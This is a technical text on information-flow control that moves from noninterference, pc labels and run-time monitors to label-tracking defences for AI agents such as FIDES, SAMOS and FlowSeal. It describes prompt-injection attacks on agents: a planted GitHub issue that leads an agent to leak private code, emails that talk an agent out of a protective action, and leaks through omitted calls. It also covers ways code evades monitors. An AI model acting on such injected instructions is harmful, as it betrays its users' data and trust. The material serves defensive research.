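Comparing only finished runs is even less suitable for programs with output. It would accept a program that prints the secret and then loops forever, since no run finishes. Askarov and colleagues therefore give a definition for such programs in which the secret may affect how many values are printed but not the values themselves. From a given public starting state, every possible output is then the beginning of one fixed sequence, and an observer learns only where the output stopped.

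This limits how quickly information can escape. An observer who waits for up to *t* outputs can distinguish at most *t* + 1 cases, because the program either stopped at one of *t* earlier points or reached the last output. The observer therefore learns at most log₂(*t* + 1) bits, and learning an *N*-bit secret with certainty takes at least 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 outputs. The 8-bit secret takes 255 outputs, compared with eight tests in the bit-copying loop, and each further bit roughly doubles the number of outputs.

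The protection this provides depends on the secret's size. Askarov and colleagues ran such an attack, using a separate process to check whether the numbers were still changing. A pause was taken to mean that the program had hung. A 32-bit secret leaked in less than six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. They estimated that a credit card number, which they count as 50 bits, would take about 18½ days, and they considered a 128-bit key out of reach.

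They also proved that if every *N*-bit value is equally likely, watching *t* outputs raises the chance of a correct guess by at most *t*/2<sup>*N*</sup>. But some passwords are much more likely than others. If a password comes from a known list of 10,000 common ones, a program can count through the list instead of through every possible string.

These bounds apply to a single run, and a service that restarts after every hang allows many. Suppose an attacker can choose *k* in the following program:

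```
if bit k of x is 1 then loop forever
```

Each run leaks one bit. Eight runs, with *k* from 0 to 7, reveal the whole 8-bit secret, so the leak again takes as little work as the bit-copying loop.

A crash can leak information as well as an endless loop can. Askarov and colleagues replaced the loop in their FlowCaml program with a function that calls itself until memory for calls runs out. Ordinary programs can also crash by accident in many ways. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, describes a login routine that checks whether a user's key is acceptable and builds and sends a reply only if it is. If sending the reply caused a crash, anyone watching would learn that the server had accepted the key.

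Running time can also leak information. Suppose a routine compares a four-digit PIN with the correct one, digit by digit, and stops at the first mistake. Someone who can measure the delay precisely enough can find the first digit in at most ten attempts, then each of the others in the same way, so the whole PIN takes at most 40 attempts instead of 10,000. Every run finishes and every wrong guess produces the same message, so under a definition that compares only messages, this routine is equivalent to one that always takes the same time. To cover timing, the definition has to treat the time of each output as something the observer sees. Chong's lecture, following a classification from 1973, also lists heat, noise, power consumption and resource exhaustion among such *covert channels*.

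Termination matters for integrity too. If a malformed invoice can make a payment program hang before it pays the rent, the sender can prevent a trusted action. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this because it only compares runs that both finish.

### Benign and hostile code

How much of this matters depends mainly on who wrote the program. A hostile programmer can get past a taint tracker with the bit-copying loop and, if a stricter tool blocks the loop, can leak information by making the program hang or crash. Bay and Askarov therefore argue in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification* that untrusted code needs a definition that also covers these channels. They consider the weaker definition a practical choice for code that is trusted not to exploit them aggressively. Neither definition works well for a system that mixes trusted and untrusted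 code.

Russo, Sabelfeld and Li (2009) argue in *Implicit flows in malicious and nonmalicious code* that implicit flows in benign code are often harmless, because an attacker cannot use them to extract secrets efficiently. Evidence from real JavaScript programs mostly supports this. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) found taint tracking sufficient for most of the security problems they studied, though some privacy-related code also required tracking the branches that ran. They found no evidence that tracking the branches that did *not* run revealed any problem that the other methods missed.

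King and colleagues obtained a rather different picture from Java code for logins and encryption, which they chose because it handles secrets directly. They used a checker that follows both explicit and implicit flows:

| | Explicit flows | Implicit flows |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 17 | 870 |
| Confirmed | 17 | 145 |
| False | 0 | 725 |

Implicit flows accounted for 89 percent of the confirmed leaks and all the false alarms. Most of the alarms concerned crashes and other exceptions that might occur after the program had examined a secret. King and colleagues counted an alarm as confirmed if the program could actually take the reported path. They did not test whether an attacker could extract anything useful that way, so the 145 leaks do not contradict the view that such flows are often harmless.

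Benign code can still leak a whole secret if an attacker can query it repeatedly. In an example from King and colleagues, a function reports whether a secret number *x* is greater than a number the caller supplies. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but the caller can halve the remaining range every time and find an 8-bit secret in eight calls. They also cite attacks on real encryption software whose error reports revealed the stage at which a decryption had failed. The programmers did not intend to leak anything, but attackers could use those reports to recover the private key.

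The argument from inefficiency also concerns secrets, where an attacker usually needs many bits. It is much weaker for integrity. The support script is benign code, yet a customer can make it restore last night's backup by sending the word "broken" once.

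## Tracking control as well as data

Many methods for catching implicit flows build on the *pc label*, which is the join of the labels of everything that influenced which instruction is running. "Pc" stands for program counter, the part of a processor that holds the address of the next instruction. The pc label starts at the bottom of the lattice, rises when the program branches on restricted data, and falls again once the branches rejoin. In an AI agent, the counterpart is the context label, the join of the labels of everything the planner's model has read so far.

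### Rules that cover both branches

A compiler can work out the pc label from a program's text before the program runs. In 1996, Volpano, Smith and Irvine published rules for this as a *type system*, the kind of check compilers already use to stop a program from dividing a number by a word. Each variable has one fixed label. The symbol ⊑ means "at or below in the lattice", so public ⊑ secret. The label of an expression *e* is the join of the labels of its variables, and constants have the lowest label.

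| Statement | The checker accepts it under a given pc label if |
|---|---|
| `x = e` | label(*e*) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(*x*) |
| `if e then A else B` | it accepts both *A* and *B* under pc ⊔ label(*e*) |
| `while e do A` | it accepts *A* under pc ⊔ label(*e*) |
| `A; B` | it accepts both *A* and *B* under pc |

In the program `if h then l = 1 else l = 0`, *h* is secret and *l* is public. The test raises the pc label to public ⊔ secret = secret. The assignment `l = 1` then requires public ⊔ secret ⊑ public, which is false, so the checker rejects the program. Because the checker examines both branches, it doesn't need the value of *h*, and it also catches information that passes through an assignment the program skips.

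The rules guarantee noninterference because a public expression contains only public variables, so it has the same value in any two runs that agree on the public data. Under a secret pc label, the checker also accepts assignments only to secret variables. Two such runs can therefore take different branches only at a test on secret data, and neither changes a public variable until the branches rejoin. The guarantee is termination-insensitive because a loop whose termination depends on a secret may contain no assignment for the checker to reject.

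For integrity, we can treat a call to a sink as an assignment to a variable with the highest label the sink accepts. In the landlord program, the test on the email raises the pc label to untrusted. The payment then fails the check, even though the account number and the amount are trusted. The same rule blocks a login after a correct password unless the programmer endorses the result of the password test.

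The rules also reject harmless programs. One example, which King and colleagues point out, is a program that assigns the same constant in both branches. Another is a program that sets *l* to 1 in a secret branch and overwrites it with 0 on the next line.

### The same label at run time

Checking the program text works best when all the code is available at compile time. JavaScript programs can build new code while they run, so much of the research on JavaScript attaches labels to values at run time instead. *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues, 2015) sets out the usual rules. A branch joins the label of its test to the pc label, as before. An assignment `x = e` gives *x* the new label label(*e*) ⊔ pc instead of being accepted or rejected, so a variable can change from public to secret as the program runs.

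These rules miss skipped assignments, and a small change to the two-variable program from the previous section produces an exact copy of the secret:

```
t = 1
l = 1
if h then t = 0
if t then l = 0
output l
```

| | h = 0 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| t after the first test | 1, public | 0, secret |
| Second test | true, on public data | false, on secret data |
| l after the second test | 0, public | 1, public |
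| Output | 0 | 1 |

As before, the result is public in both runs, but this time *l* ends equal to *h*.

Fixed labels do not have this problem. If *t* is public, the type rules reject `t = 0`. If *t* is secret and *l* is public, they reject `l = 0`. If both are secret, they reject the output.

### Stopping the run

The simplest repair, *no-sensitive-upgrade*, allows an assignment to *x* only if the pc label is at or below *x*'s current label. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program. Bichhawat and colleagues credit the check to Zdancewic. In the example, the monitor stops the run at `t = 0` when *h* is 1, but the program finishes and outputs 0 when *h* is 0.

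With this check, any two runs that start with the same public data and finish will end with the same public data. An observer who notices that the output is missing still learns that *h* was 1, but termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak. The check helps more with larger secrets. The bit-copying loop, which used to leak all eight bits of *x*, now stops at the first 1, so the observer learns only whether *x* was zero.

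A program can also leak a secret by making the monitor stop it. In the previous section's counting attack, an assignment to a public variable can replace the endless loop. The monitor stops the program at that assignment, so the last number printed is still the secret.

No-sensitive-upgrade also stops programs that leak nothing. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* gives the example of a program that tests the user's secret location, sets a variable to "Home" if the location falls within a certain range, and builds the message "You are at Home". The program never sends the message anywhere, but the monitor still stops it at the first assignment.

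Austin and Flanagan's *permissive upgrade* lets the assignment go ahead but marks the variable as *partially leaked*, written P. This means that the value is secret in this run but might be public in a run with different secrets. With two ordinary labels, `x = e` gives *x*

- label(*e*), if the pc label is public;
- secret ⊔ label(*e*), if the pc label is secret and *x* was already secret;
- P in every other case.

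Joining any label with P gives P, and the monitor stops the program if the program branches on a P value. In the example with *h* = 1, `t = 0` marks *t* as P, and the monitor stops the program one line later, at `if t`. If the program never tested *t*, or overwrote it with a constant before the test, it could continue.

Researchers disagree about which other uses of a P value are dangerous. Austin and Flanagan allow a program to store one in an object. The WebKit monitor of Bichhawat and colleagues does not, because other code in the browser may read the object without going through the monitor. Consider a program that sets *l* to 0, changes it to 1 if *h* is true, and then stores *l* in an object. If *h* is false, the object contains an ordinary public 0, and nothing in that run shows that another run would have stored a P value. The monitor can only prevent the leak by stopping the other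 run. It still allows P values in local variables, because WebKit's compiler often generates assignments inside branches even though the program never uses the results, and plain no-sensitive-upgrade would halt at those assignments unnecessarily.

The P mark is more complicated in lattices with more than two labels. If labels are sets of readers, the monitor can keep a separate public, secret or P mark for each reader. For lattices in general, Bichhawat and colleagues give every label *A* a partially leaked version, *A*⋆. When a variable is labelled *A*⋆, *A* is a lower bound on the labels it might have in other runs.

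### Raising labels in both runs

Both repairs leave the observer a clue because they stop one run and let the other finish. An *upgrade statement* avoids this by raising a variable's label whether or not the program took the branch:

```
t = 1
l = 1
if h then t = 0
upgrade(t)
if t then l = 0
upgrade(l)
output l
```

Now *t* is secret after the first test in both runs, and *l* is secret after the second. The monitor stops at `output l` whatever *h* is, so the observer learns nothing.

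For their JavaScript study, Staicu and colleagues used testing to place these upgrade statements automatically. They ran each program under permissive upgrade, inserted an upgrade wherever the monitor would have stopped execution, and repeated this until the tests needed no more upgrades. The method can miss an upgrade if the tests never take the branch that needs it.

A *hybrid* monitor uses static analysis instead. When the program branches on secret data, the monitor looks up every variable that either branch might assign and raises their labels, which in the example has the same effect as the two upgrades. This is harder when a branch writes through a pointer or calls an unknown function, because the analysis has to assume that many variables might change. The analysis also cannot examine code that the program has not generated yet.

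| Method | h = 0 | h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type rules | rejected before running | rejected before running |
| Run-time pc label only | outputs 0 | outputs 1 |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | outputs 0 | stops at `t = 0` |
| Permissive upgrade | outputs 0 | stops at `if t` |
| Upgrade statements or hybrid monitor | stops at the output | stops at the output |

*Secure multi-execution* runs the program once for each label instead of stopping it. In the public run, the system replaces every secret input with a default value, and only this run may produce public output. If the default for *h* is 0, the example always outputs 0. Bichhawat and colleagues object that the number of runs grows with the number of labels, and that it is unclear how a program could release a secret deliberately.

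### Where a branch ends

The monitor also has to lower the pc label at the right time. If it lowers the label too early, it misses flows, and if too late, it labels unrelated data as secret. With plain `if` and `while` blocks, it can keep a stack of pc labels, adding one when the program enters a block and removing it when the program leaves. This fails for the loop in the previous section, where a secret test could make the program jump past an assignment outside the test's own block.

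The general solution uses the test's *immediate post-dominator*, the first instruction that the program is certain to reach whichever way the test goes. Here, that is the instruction after the loop, so the assignment `y = 0` runs under a secret pc label and no-sensitive-upgrade stops it.

The WebKit monitor finds these points with a small amount of static analysis. Before a function runs, the monitor maps which instructions can follow which and computes the post-dominator of every branch. When the program reaches a branch, the monitor pushes the new pc label onto the stack with the branch's post-dominator, and removes the label when the program reaches that post-dominator.

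Exceptions make this harder. An *exception* is an error that abandons the current function and jumps to a handler, which may be in a function further up the chain of calls. Suppose function *g* throws an exception if *h* is true, and its caller *f* catches it and sets *l* to 1. The test in *g* now controls an assignment in *f*, and the two paths rejoin only after the handler. Mapping every such jump would mean redoing the analysis at every function call.

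Bichhawat and colleagues instead add an artificial exit to each function that might throw an exception it does not catch. The function's own map then needs only a path to that exit, and the monitor keeps the raised pc label until the program has passed the handler. If no function in the call chain has a handler, the monitor ignores these paths. An uncaught exception then ends the program, and termination-insensitive noninterference permits this as long as the observer cannot see the error message.

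They measured how much longer JavaScript took to run with the monitor:

| Test | Basic monitor | Optimised monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SunSpider, a set of small benchmark programs | 121% | 45% |
| Start-up code of nine popular websites | about 29% | about 29% |
| JSBench, a benchmark based on real web code | about 38% | about 38% |

The optimised version starts labelling a function's local variables only when the function reads a shared-memory value whose label differs from the pc label. The optimisation helped less on websites, whose code reads shared memory more often.

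The percentages compare the monitor with a browser whose just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into fast machine code, was switched off. The ordinary browser ran SunSpider far faster with that compiler on, so the percentages understate the slowdown a user would see on programs of that kind. But on the nine websites, switching the compiler on made the start-up code slower. The monitor also did not yet cover the browser's built-in functions, including those that change the page, so a complete version would probably slow the browser more.

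### Turning control into data

Static analysis tools do not slow a program down, because they read its text without running it. In *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2015) found a way to catch implicit flows with an ordinary data tracker. Tizen is an operating system for Samsung televisions, watches and phones. Their tool was meant to help the Tizen app store examine programs before publishing them.

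The tool works on a form of the program that compilers commonly use, in which every assignment creates a new numbered variable. Where branches meet, a *phi function* selects the version that came from the branch the program took. In this form, the example looks like this:

```
t1 = 1
l1 = 1
if h then t2 = 0         // pseudo-use of h
t3 = phi(t1, t2)
if t3 then l2 = 0        // pseudo-use of t3
l3 = phi(l1, l2)
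output l3
```

Before tracking taint, the tool adds a *pseudo-use* of the test to each assignment that depends on it, as though the assignment had read the tested variable. This taints *t2*, which appears to read *h*. A phi function's result is tainted if any of its inputs is, so *t3* is tainted too, and the same two steps taint *l2* and *l3*. The tool reports the leak without knowing which branch runs. It would also report a program that assigned the same constant in both branches.

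Song and colleagues tested the tool on 30 sample apps, the only ones available to them. It found one leak, in an app called FriendFinder, which sent the file path of the user's profile picture to another device over Bluetooth. They concede that an analyst might consider this normal for such an app. The path reached Bluetooth as a direct copy, so a plain taint tracker would have found it too. The largest app contained 129,375 instructions and took less than 23 seconds to analyse. The test therefore shows that tracking control is practical for apps of this size, but not that it finds leaks a plain taint tracker would miss.

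To reduce analysts' work, the tool ranks its alarms by severity and then by the distance between source and sink, on the assumption that a longer path is less threatening. That may be reasonable for benign apps, but a hostile programmer could lengthen the path on purpose.

### Comparing values where branches meet

WANILLA, the WebAssembly checker of Scherer and colleagues, removes some false alarms by tracking values as well as labels. It computes the values each variable could hold at each point, and taints everything the program assigns inside a tainted branch. Where the branches rejoin, it compares the possible runs. If a variable has the same value in both runs, it removes the taint. If the values differ and either is tainted, it taints both.

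In the example, after the first test, *t* is 0 and tainted in one run, and 1 and clean in the other. Because the values differ, WANILLA taints *t* in both runs. This makes the second test tainted in both runs, *l* becomes tainted in the same way, and the checker reports the output.

By contrast, WANILLA accepts the routine that overwrites a session number with zeros before calling the logger. Type rules would reject this routine because it writes to memory after testing a secret, but the bytes it writes are zero in every run, so WANILLA clears their taint.

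The analysis needs labels as well as values. The same message also has a public part that could contain anything, so comparing possible values alone would suggest that the logger might see different data in different runs. The clean label shows that this difference does not come from the secret.

Analysing two copies of a program together can also prove noninterference, but Scherer and colleagues consider that this requires too much computation for low-level code. They report that WANILLA was more precise and missed fewer problems than two earlier analysers on a benchmark of 82 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) checked for unsafe sources of random numbers. But if the checker cannot determine where the branches rejoin, it has to keep the taint until the end of the function.

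### False alarms in security code

King and colleagues applied type rules like the ones above to six Java routines, marking data such as passwords and encryption keys as secret and the outputs as public. They then checked each of the 887 resulting alarms by hand.

| Routine | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Login with a password | 7 | 3 |
| Login with an interactive dialogue | 23 | 19 |
| Login with a public key | 170 | 111 |
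| RSA encryption | 218 | 186 |
| MD5 hashing | 209 | 199 |
| DES encryption | 260 | 207 |

The pc label was fairly accurate for ordinary branches, which caused 46 alarms, 14 of them false. Most of the false alarms came from possible crashes. Almost any line of Java can crash, for instance by using an object that does not exist (475 alarms, 455 false) or reading past the end of an array (233 alarms, 204 false). When the checker wrongly treats a crash as possible, it also treats the rest of the program as depending on a secret, which leads to more false alarms.

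Nearly every line of the code that prepares a DES key raised an alarm. King and colleagues confirmed by hand that none of those lines could fail, but a checker would need the exact contents of several tables to prove it.

Programmers who use such checkers find ways to silence them. Civitas, a voting system of more than 13,000 lines, contained 568 empty error handlers, which catch an exception and do nothing. In 429 of them, the programmers named the exception `imposs`, for "impossible", and in another 13, `unlikely`. An empty handler removes the checker's warning even if the exception can occur.

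Many of the confirmed leaks were minor. In one, the size of the encrypted output depended on the size of the secret input. In another, a login server revealed that a user had to change their password, but only to someone who had just entered the correct password. King and colleagues recommend reviewing explicit flows first, then implicit flows from ordinary branches, and finally those from exceptions.

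### Label creep

Even without crashes, restrictive labels tend to spread gradually until the system refuses ordinary operations, a problem called *label creep*. A join never lowers a label, and a raised pc label affects everything the program assigns in the branch, including constants. Labels come down only when the program overwrites a value with less restricted data or someone deliberately endorses or declassifies it.

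Staicu and colleagues measured label creep in 56 JavaScript programs as the share of all assignments so far that had stored a sensitive value. The share rose steadily in most programs and peaked at 20 percent on average. It was 45.4 percent lower with taint tracking alone than with a run-time pc label. Permissive upgrade added about 0.3 percent to the pc label's figure. Nearly all the extra creep therefore came from labeling what the program did inside branches, rather than from accounting for the assignments it skipped.

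How the monitor treated skipped assignments mattered much more for how often it would stop a program. No-sensitive-upgrade would have stopped programs at 5.46 times as many places in the code as permissive upgrade, and most stops under permissive upgrade were false alarms too.

Following branches also takes more work. In the browser programs, the average number of operations that handled labels rose from 5,919 with taint tracking to 19,555 with a pc label and 20,890 with permissive upgrade. The increase was small for command-injection flaws in server code.

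### Whether the alarms are worth it

The server-side programs account for most of the cases in which Staicu and colleagues found taint tracking sufficient. Stricter methods reported additional flows in five of these programs, but all the additional reports were false alarms.

In the ten browser programs, by contrast, only implicit flows connected the sources to the sinks, and tracking with a pc label detected all ten. These programs identified users by their device or looked for traces of the sites users had visited. For example, browsers do not let a page read a user's history, but they used to show visited links in a different colour. A script could test the colour and report the result without copying any secret data.

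Staicu and colleagues chose programs in which earlier research had already found a weakness, so their evidence doesn't cover flaws that nobody had thought to look for. They could detect a flow through a skipped assignment only if their tests had led them to insert an upgrade there. Most of the programs were also written without malicious intent, and the researchers expect attackers to use such flows when stronger defences block the easier ones.

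Some researchers have compromised by tracking only some implicit flows. Staicu and colleagues cite Bao and others, who follow only certain tests because following all of them causes many false alarms. They also cite Kang and others, who add implicit flows to a taint tracker selectively and argue that these flows matter even in trusted programs.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a false alarm. King and colleagues call an alarm false if the program can never take the reported path. Staicu and colleagues also call an alarm false if the attacker could not use the flow to exploit the weakness under study. In one of their examples, a program tests a visitor's input and then stores a constant. If the program later ran that constant as code, a monitor with a pc label would raise an alarm. They consider this alarm false because the visitor controls whether the code runs but not what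 it contains.

That standard suits code injection, but it would also dismiss an alarm about the landlord payment.

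## One label for everything an agent has read

The methods in the previous section work only on programs whose branches can be identified. A type checker checks both branches before the program runs, and a run-time monitor tracks which test was just evaluated and where the paths rejoin. Neither works on an AI agent's decisions. When an assistant reads an email and then asks to transfer money, the test that led to the request is somewhere in the language model's arithmetic, and no one can identify where.

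### Why the output gets every label

A language model computes each *token* of its output (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it. Any phrase in an email can therefore affect any part of the next tool request, including which tool the model names, which arguments it supplies and whether it makes a request at all. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls propagating labels through language models an open problem. Information-flow control depends on keeping flows apart, but a model mixes all its inputs, so for now one can only assume that the output carries the labels of every input.

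Using one label for everything an agent has read means applying the taint rule for `x = e` with the whole conversation as *e*. Once the model has read a confidential report and a stranger's newsletter, even a reply of "OK" is labeled secret and untrusted.

Comparing the output with the inputs does not reliably show which inputs influenced it, because an email may have caused the model to pick one genuine account number instead of another.

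Finer input labels do not help by themselves either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling each message by its role, or each piece of web text by the site it came from. But the reply's label is the join of the labels on everything the model reads, so one untrusted line in a long trusted document affects it as much as an untrusted document would.

### The tracking loop

Costa and colleagues named their system FIDES. Its simplest version attaches a label to every message and carries the labels around the agent loop:

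1. A message arrives from the user or from a tool. The planner adds it to the conversation and joins its label to the *context label*, which covers everything the model has read so far.
2. The software sends the conversation to the model and gives the reply the context label.
3. If the reply asks for a tool, the planner prepares a call with a *call label*, for the decision to use that tool, and an *argument label* for each value in the request.
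4. The software checks these labels against a policy. If the call violates the policy, the run stops.
5. Otherwise the tool runs, and the software labels its result.
6. The result goes back to step 1 as a new message.

Write ℓ<sub>call</sub> for the call label and ℓ<sub>1</sub>, …, ℓ<sub>n</sub> for the argument labels. The label in step 5 is

ℓ<sub>result</sub> = ℓ<sub>call</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> ⊔ (the labels of all stored data the tool may read)

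The software puts the same label on any stored data that the tool may change.

In this basic version, the call label and the argument labels all equal the context label, because the model writes the whole request in one reply. They can differ if the software inserts a value that the model has not read. For example, a user asks the assistant to forward the latest email to a colleague. If the software fills in the text without showing it to the model, the decision to send the email can be trusted even though its text can't be.

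Because a result's label includes the call label, if the assistant reads a stranger's email and then looks up a number in the address book, the number comes back as untrusted. The email may have influenced which entry the model asked for. TaintDroid similarly joins the label of an array's index with the label of the array. Labels also persist across conversations. If the assistant saves a note after reading the email, the note is untrusted, and so is any later conversation that reads it.

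### Trusted action and permitted flow

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for step 4. In both, a label consists of a trust level and the set of people who may read the data.

The *trusted action* policy applies to consequential calls such as payments. A call may run only if its call label and all its argument labels are trusted:

ℓ<sub>call</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>1</sub> ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ<sub>n</sub> = (trusted, any readers)

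The *permitted flow* policy applies to calls that send data. Let *R* be the set of people who can read the data at its destination, such as the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat, and let *S* be the set of people allowed to read the argument. The call may run only if *R* ⊆ *S*.

Other calls need no check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which largely follows the same scheme, always allows calls without consequences.

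Permitted flow alone limits what a prompt injection can disclose but does not stop the injection. An attacker's email can still make the assistant send a misleading message if the recipients are allowed to read everything the message could contain. Trusted action alone lets the assistant send confidential data to outsiders, but only if it has read nothing untrusted. Costa and colleagues treat such a disclosure as intentional. This arrangement is called *robust declassification*, which means that an attacker cannot trigger the release of a secret. The model can still release one by mistake.

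### Running the policies on an inbox

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post about using these ideas in products, gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The software treats each email's sender and recipients as the people allowed to read it. Suppose it also marks the text of every email as untrusted.

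| Step | Context trust | Context readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | trusted | everyone |
| The assistant reads Priya's email | untrusted | Alex, Priya |
| The assistant reads Marco's email | untrusted | Alex |

The last set is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The two policies then treat possible replies as follows:

| Reply | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|
| To Priya, before reading Marco's email | refuse | allow |
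| To Priya, after reading both | refuse | refuse |
| To Marco, after reading both | refuse | refuse |
| To Marco, after reading both, if Priya had copied him in | refuse | allow |

Permitted flow prevents the assistant from sending Marco the sales figures. It also blocks a reply to Priya once the assistant has opened Marco's email, because the reply might reveal what Marco wrote. The assistant could have sent Priya the same reply before opening that email, so whether it can answer the messages depends on the order in which it reads them.

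Trusted action refuses every reply, so it is useless for answering email. Microsoft therefore combines the policies less strictly in its example for Teams, a workplace chat program. The software allows a message if the context is trusted. If the context is untrusted, it allows the message only when every member of the channel may already read the content. Otherwise, it asks the user for approval and names the people who would gain access. An injected instruction can still cause a message to be sent, but it cannot reveal content to people who weren't already allowed to read it unless the user approves.

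Microsoft and GitHub have added an experimental context label to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line. The assistant updates the label whenever a tool returns a result and attaches the label to each tool call. So far it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools.

### Keeping the label at a gateway

A system can keep the context label outside the agent. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool requests and results. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis, proposes SAMOS, a system that places a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway can observe every request that passes through it, so it can keep one label for the session without changing the planner.

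SAMOS labels tools instead of data, because Ntousakis considers labelling individual pieces of data too hard to scale. A developer or administrator gives each tool two levels, each either high or low. One is for the most confidential data the tool reads, and the other is for the places it writes to. They can also mark what else the tool needs, such as particular files or network addresses. A session normally starts low, and each tool call updates the session's level.

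The thesis applies SAMOS to an attack that researchers demonstrated on GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posts an issue with planted instructions to a public repository. When the owner asks an agent to deal with open issues, the agent reads the instructions, collects information from the owner's private repositories and publishes it in the public one.

The two systems break this chain at different points. In Microsoft's, the agent may read the private repository, but its context is then both untrusted and private, so the policy blocks it from posting publicly. SAMOS blocks the private read because the session has already handled public data. That prevents the leak a step earlier, but it also stops an owner from having the agent compare a public issue with private code and report only to the owner.

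SAMOS must also detect when the agent is asking for a private file. A single GitHub tool reads files from both public and private repositories, so one fixed label does not fit it. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report the confidentiality of what it read or splitting it in two. The session label covers only confidentiality, so it would not stop a planted issue from making the agent damage the public repository without revealing anything private.

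### The context label as a pc label

The context label in Costa and colleagues' loop acts as a pc label, although they present the loop as taint tracking. For an agent, the instruction being run is the next tool call, which the model chose after reading everything in the context.

Suppose an agent handles the landlord payment from the first section. It reads the email and asks to pay the saved amount to the saved account. A taint tracker would allow the payment because both arguments are clean. But the call label is untrusted because the email is in the context, so the trusted action policy blocks the payment, just as type rules with a pc label reject the original program.

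Other designs come even closer to a pc label. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds on LIO, a programming library that keeps one *current label* for a whole computation and raises it whenever the program reads from a source. Once a program fetches a page from an untrusted site, everything it then does counts as influenced by that site. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents in which each conversation with a model gets the join of the labels of all messages sent to it.

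In an ordinary program, a pc label rises only when the program branches on restricted data, whereas the context label rises whenever the model reads such data, because anything it reads might affect a decision. If a user asks the assistant to summarise a newsletter and then pay the plumber, the software refuses the payment even if the newsletter had no effect on the decision to pay.

A pc label also falls again where the branches rejoin, but a conversation has no such point. The newsletter stays in the context, and the model may act on a sentence in it many steps later, so the context label never comes down during the conversation, which is an unchecked form of label creep. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* notes that the label can quickly become too restrictive. In tests by Costa and colleagues, enforcing policies on the basic planner cut the number of banking tasks it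 completed by more than half. Some methods try to estimate which messages influenced a reply and ignore the labels of the rest, but the basic loop does not.

### Calls that do not happen

The check in step 4 examines only calls the model requests. If a stranger's email leads the model to treat a bill as already paid, the model may finish without requesting the payment, and the software has no call to examine.

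Under the strict trusted action policy this may not matter, because the software would have refused the payment anyway once the model had read the email. It does matter for calls the software would have allowed. For example, many systems would let an assistant warn its user about a suspicious message in any context, since a warning does little harm. An attacker can then write a message that persuades the model not to warn the user.

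An omitted call can also affect a later payment that passes every check. Suppose an assistant reads suppliers' messages each evening and places a hold on any invoice that looks doubtful. The policy allows holds in an untrusted context because they are easy to undo. The next morning, in a new conversation, the user asks the assistant to pay every invoice without a hold.

| | The model places a hold | The email talks the model out of it |
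|---|---|---|
| Label on the invoice's hold field | untrusted | trusted, as before |
| Context after reading the field next morning | untrusted | trusted |
| Result | no payment | payment goes through |

Every label in the right-hand column is correct by the rules of the loop, yet the supplier's email determined that the payment would happen. This is the skipped assignment from the earlier sections, with a tool call in place of `y = 1`. No-sensitive-upgrade would prevent it by blocking the assistant from changing a trusted field in an untrusted context, but then the assistant could never place a hold.

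Omissions can breach confidentiality by revealing things to people who watch what the agent does. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an outsider shares a document with an agent and learns private facts from what the agent leaves unchanged there, even though the agent never writes anything private. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, raises the context label when the agent reads a protected record and intercepts every attempt to write or share. A separate language model then compares the proposed change with the protected records. On a real agent connected to live Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced the leak from 34.7 percent, under a prompt-based defence, to zero.

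FlowSeal could catch this attack because the unchanged parts of the document meant something only if the agent changed other parts, and each change was a tool call. If an agent conveys a fact by doing nothing, the interceptor has nothing to inspect. The guarantee also fails if the separate model wrongly approves a change. In the FIDES loop described above, ordinary software checks the policy, which does not match Shim and colleagues' claim that FIDES, unlike their system, leaves enforcement to the language model.

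The order and number of calls can also carry information. For example, an assistant might read a confidential file about a possible merger and then open a public web page only if the merger is going ahead. If the tool that opens the page takes no arguments, permitted flow has nothing to check, but the site's operator can see the visit. A policy that also checked the call label could refuse the visit, but it would then have to refuse every publicly visible call once the assistant had read anything confidential.

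### Why Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues reject noninterference for that reason. They argue that enforcing it would essentially ban any tool that may write public data from running after one that may have read secret data. They claim explicit secrecy instead, which ignores what an observer learns from the choice of path, and accept that someone who sees the sequence of calls may learn a limited amount. Their model excludes timing and the size of network messages.

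In their version of the property, the path function *g* describes what the tools do to a store of data. Queries to the model leave the store unchanged, so they contribute nothing to *g*. Each tool call contributes the tool's effect when given the arguments from that run. The property requires *g* to have the same public effects on any two stores with the same public data.

Read literally, this definition is weaker than the check the loop performs, so it is a poor guide to what the loop can stop. Suppose one tool returns a secret number, the model copies it into an argument, and another tool publishes it. The conversation is not part of the store, so *g* treats the argument as a constant. If the store held a different secret, *g* would still publish the same number, so the run satisfies the property despite the copy. The loop handles this case correctly because it labels the argument secret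 and permitted flow blocks its publication.

The trade-off also looks different for integrity. Trusted action already blocks every consequential call once the model has read untrusted text, much like the ban that Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for secrets. In return, trusted action covers the model's choice of call, which explicit secrecy does not.

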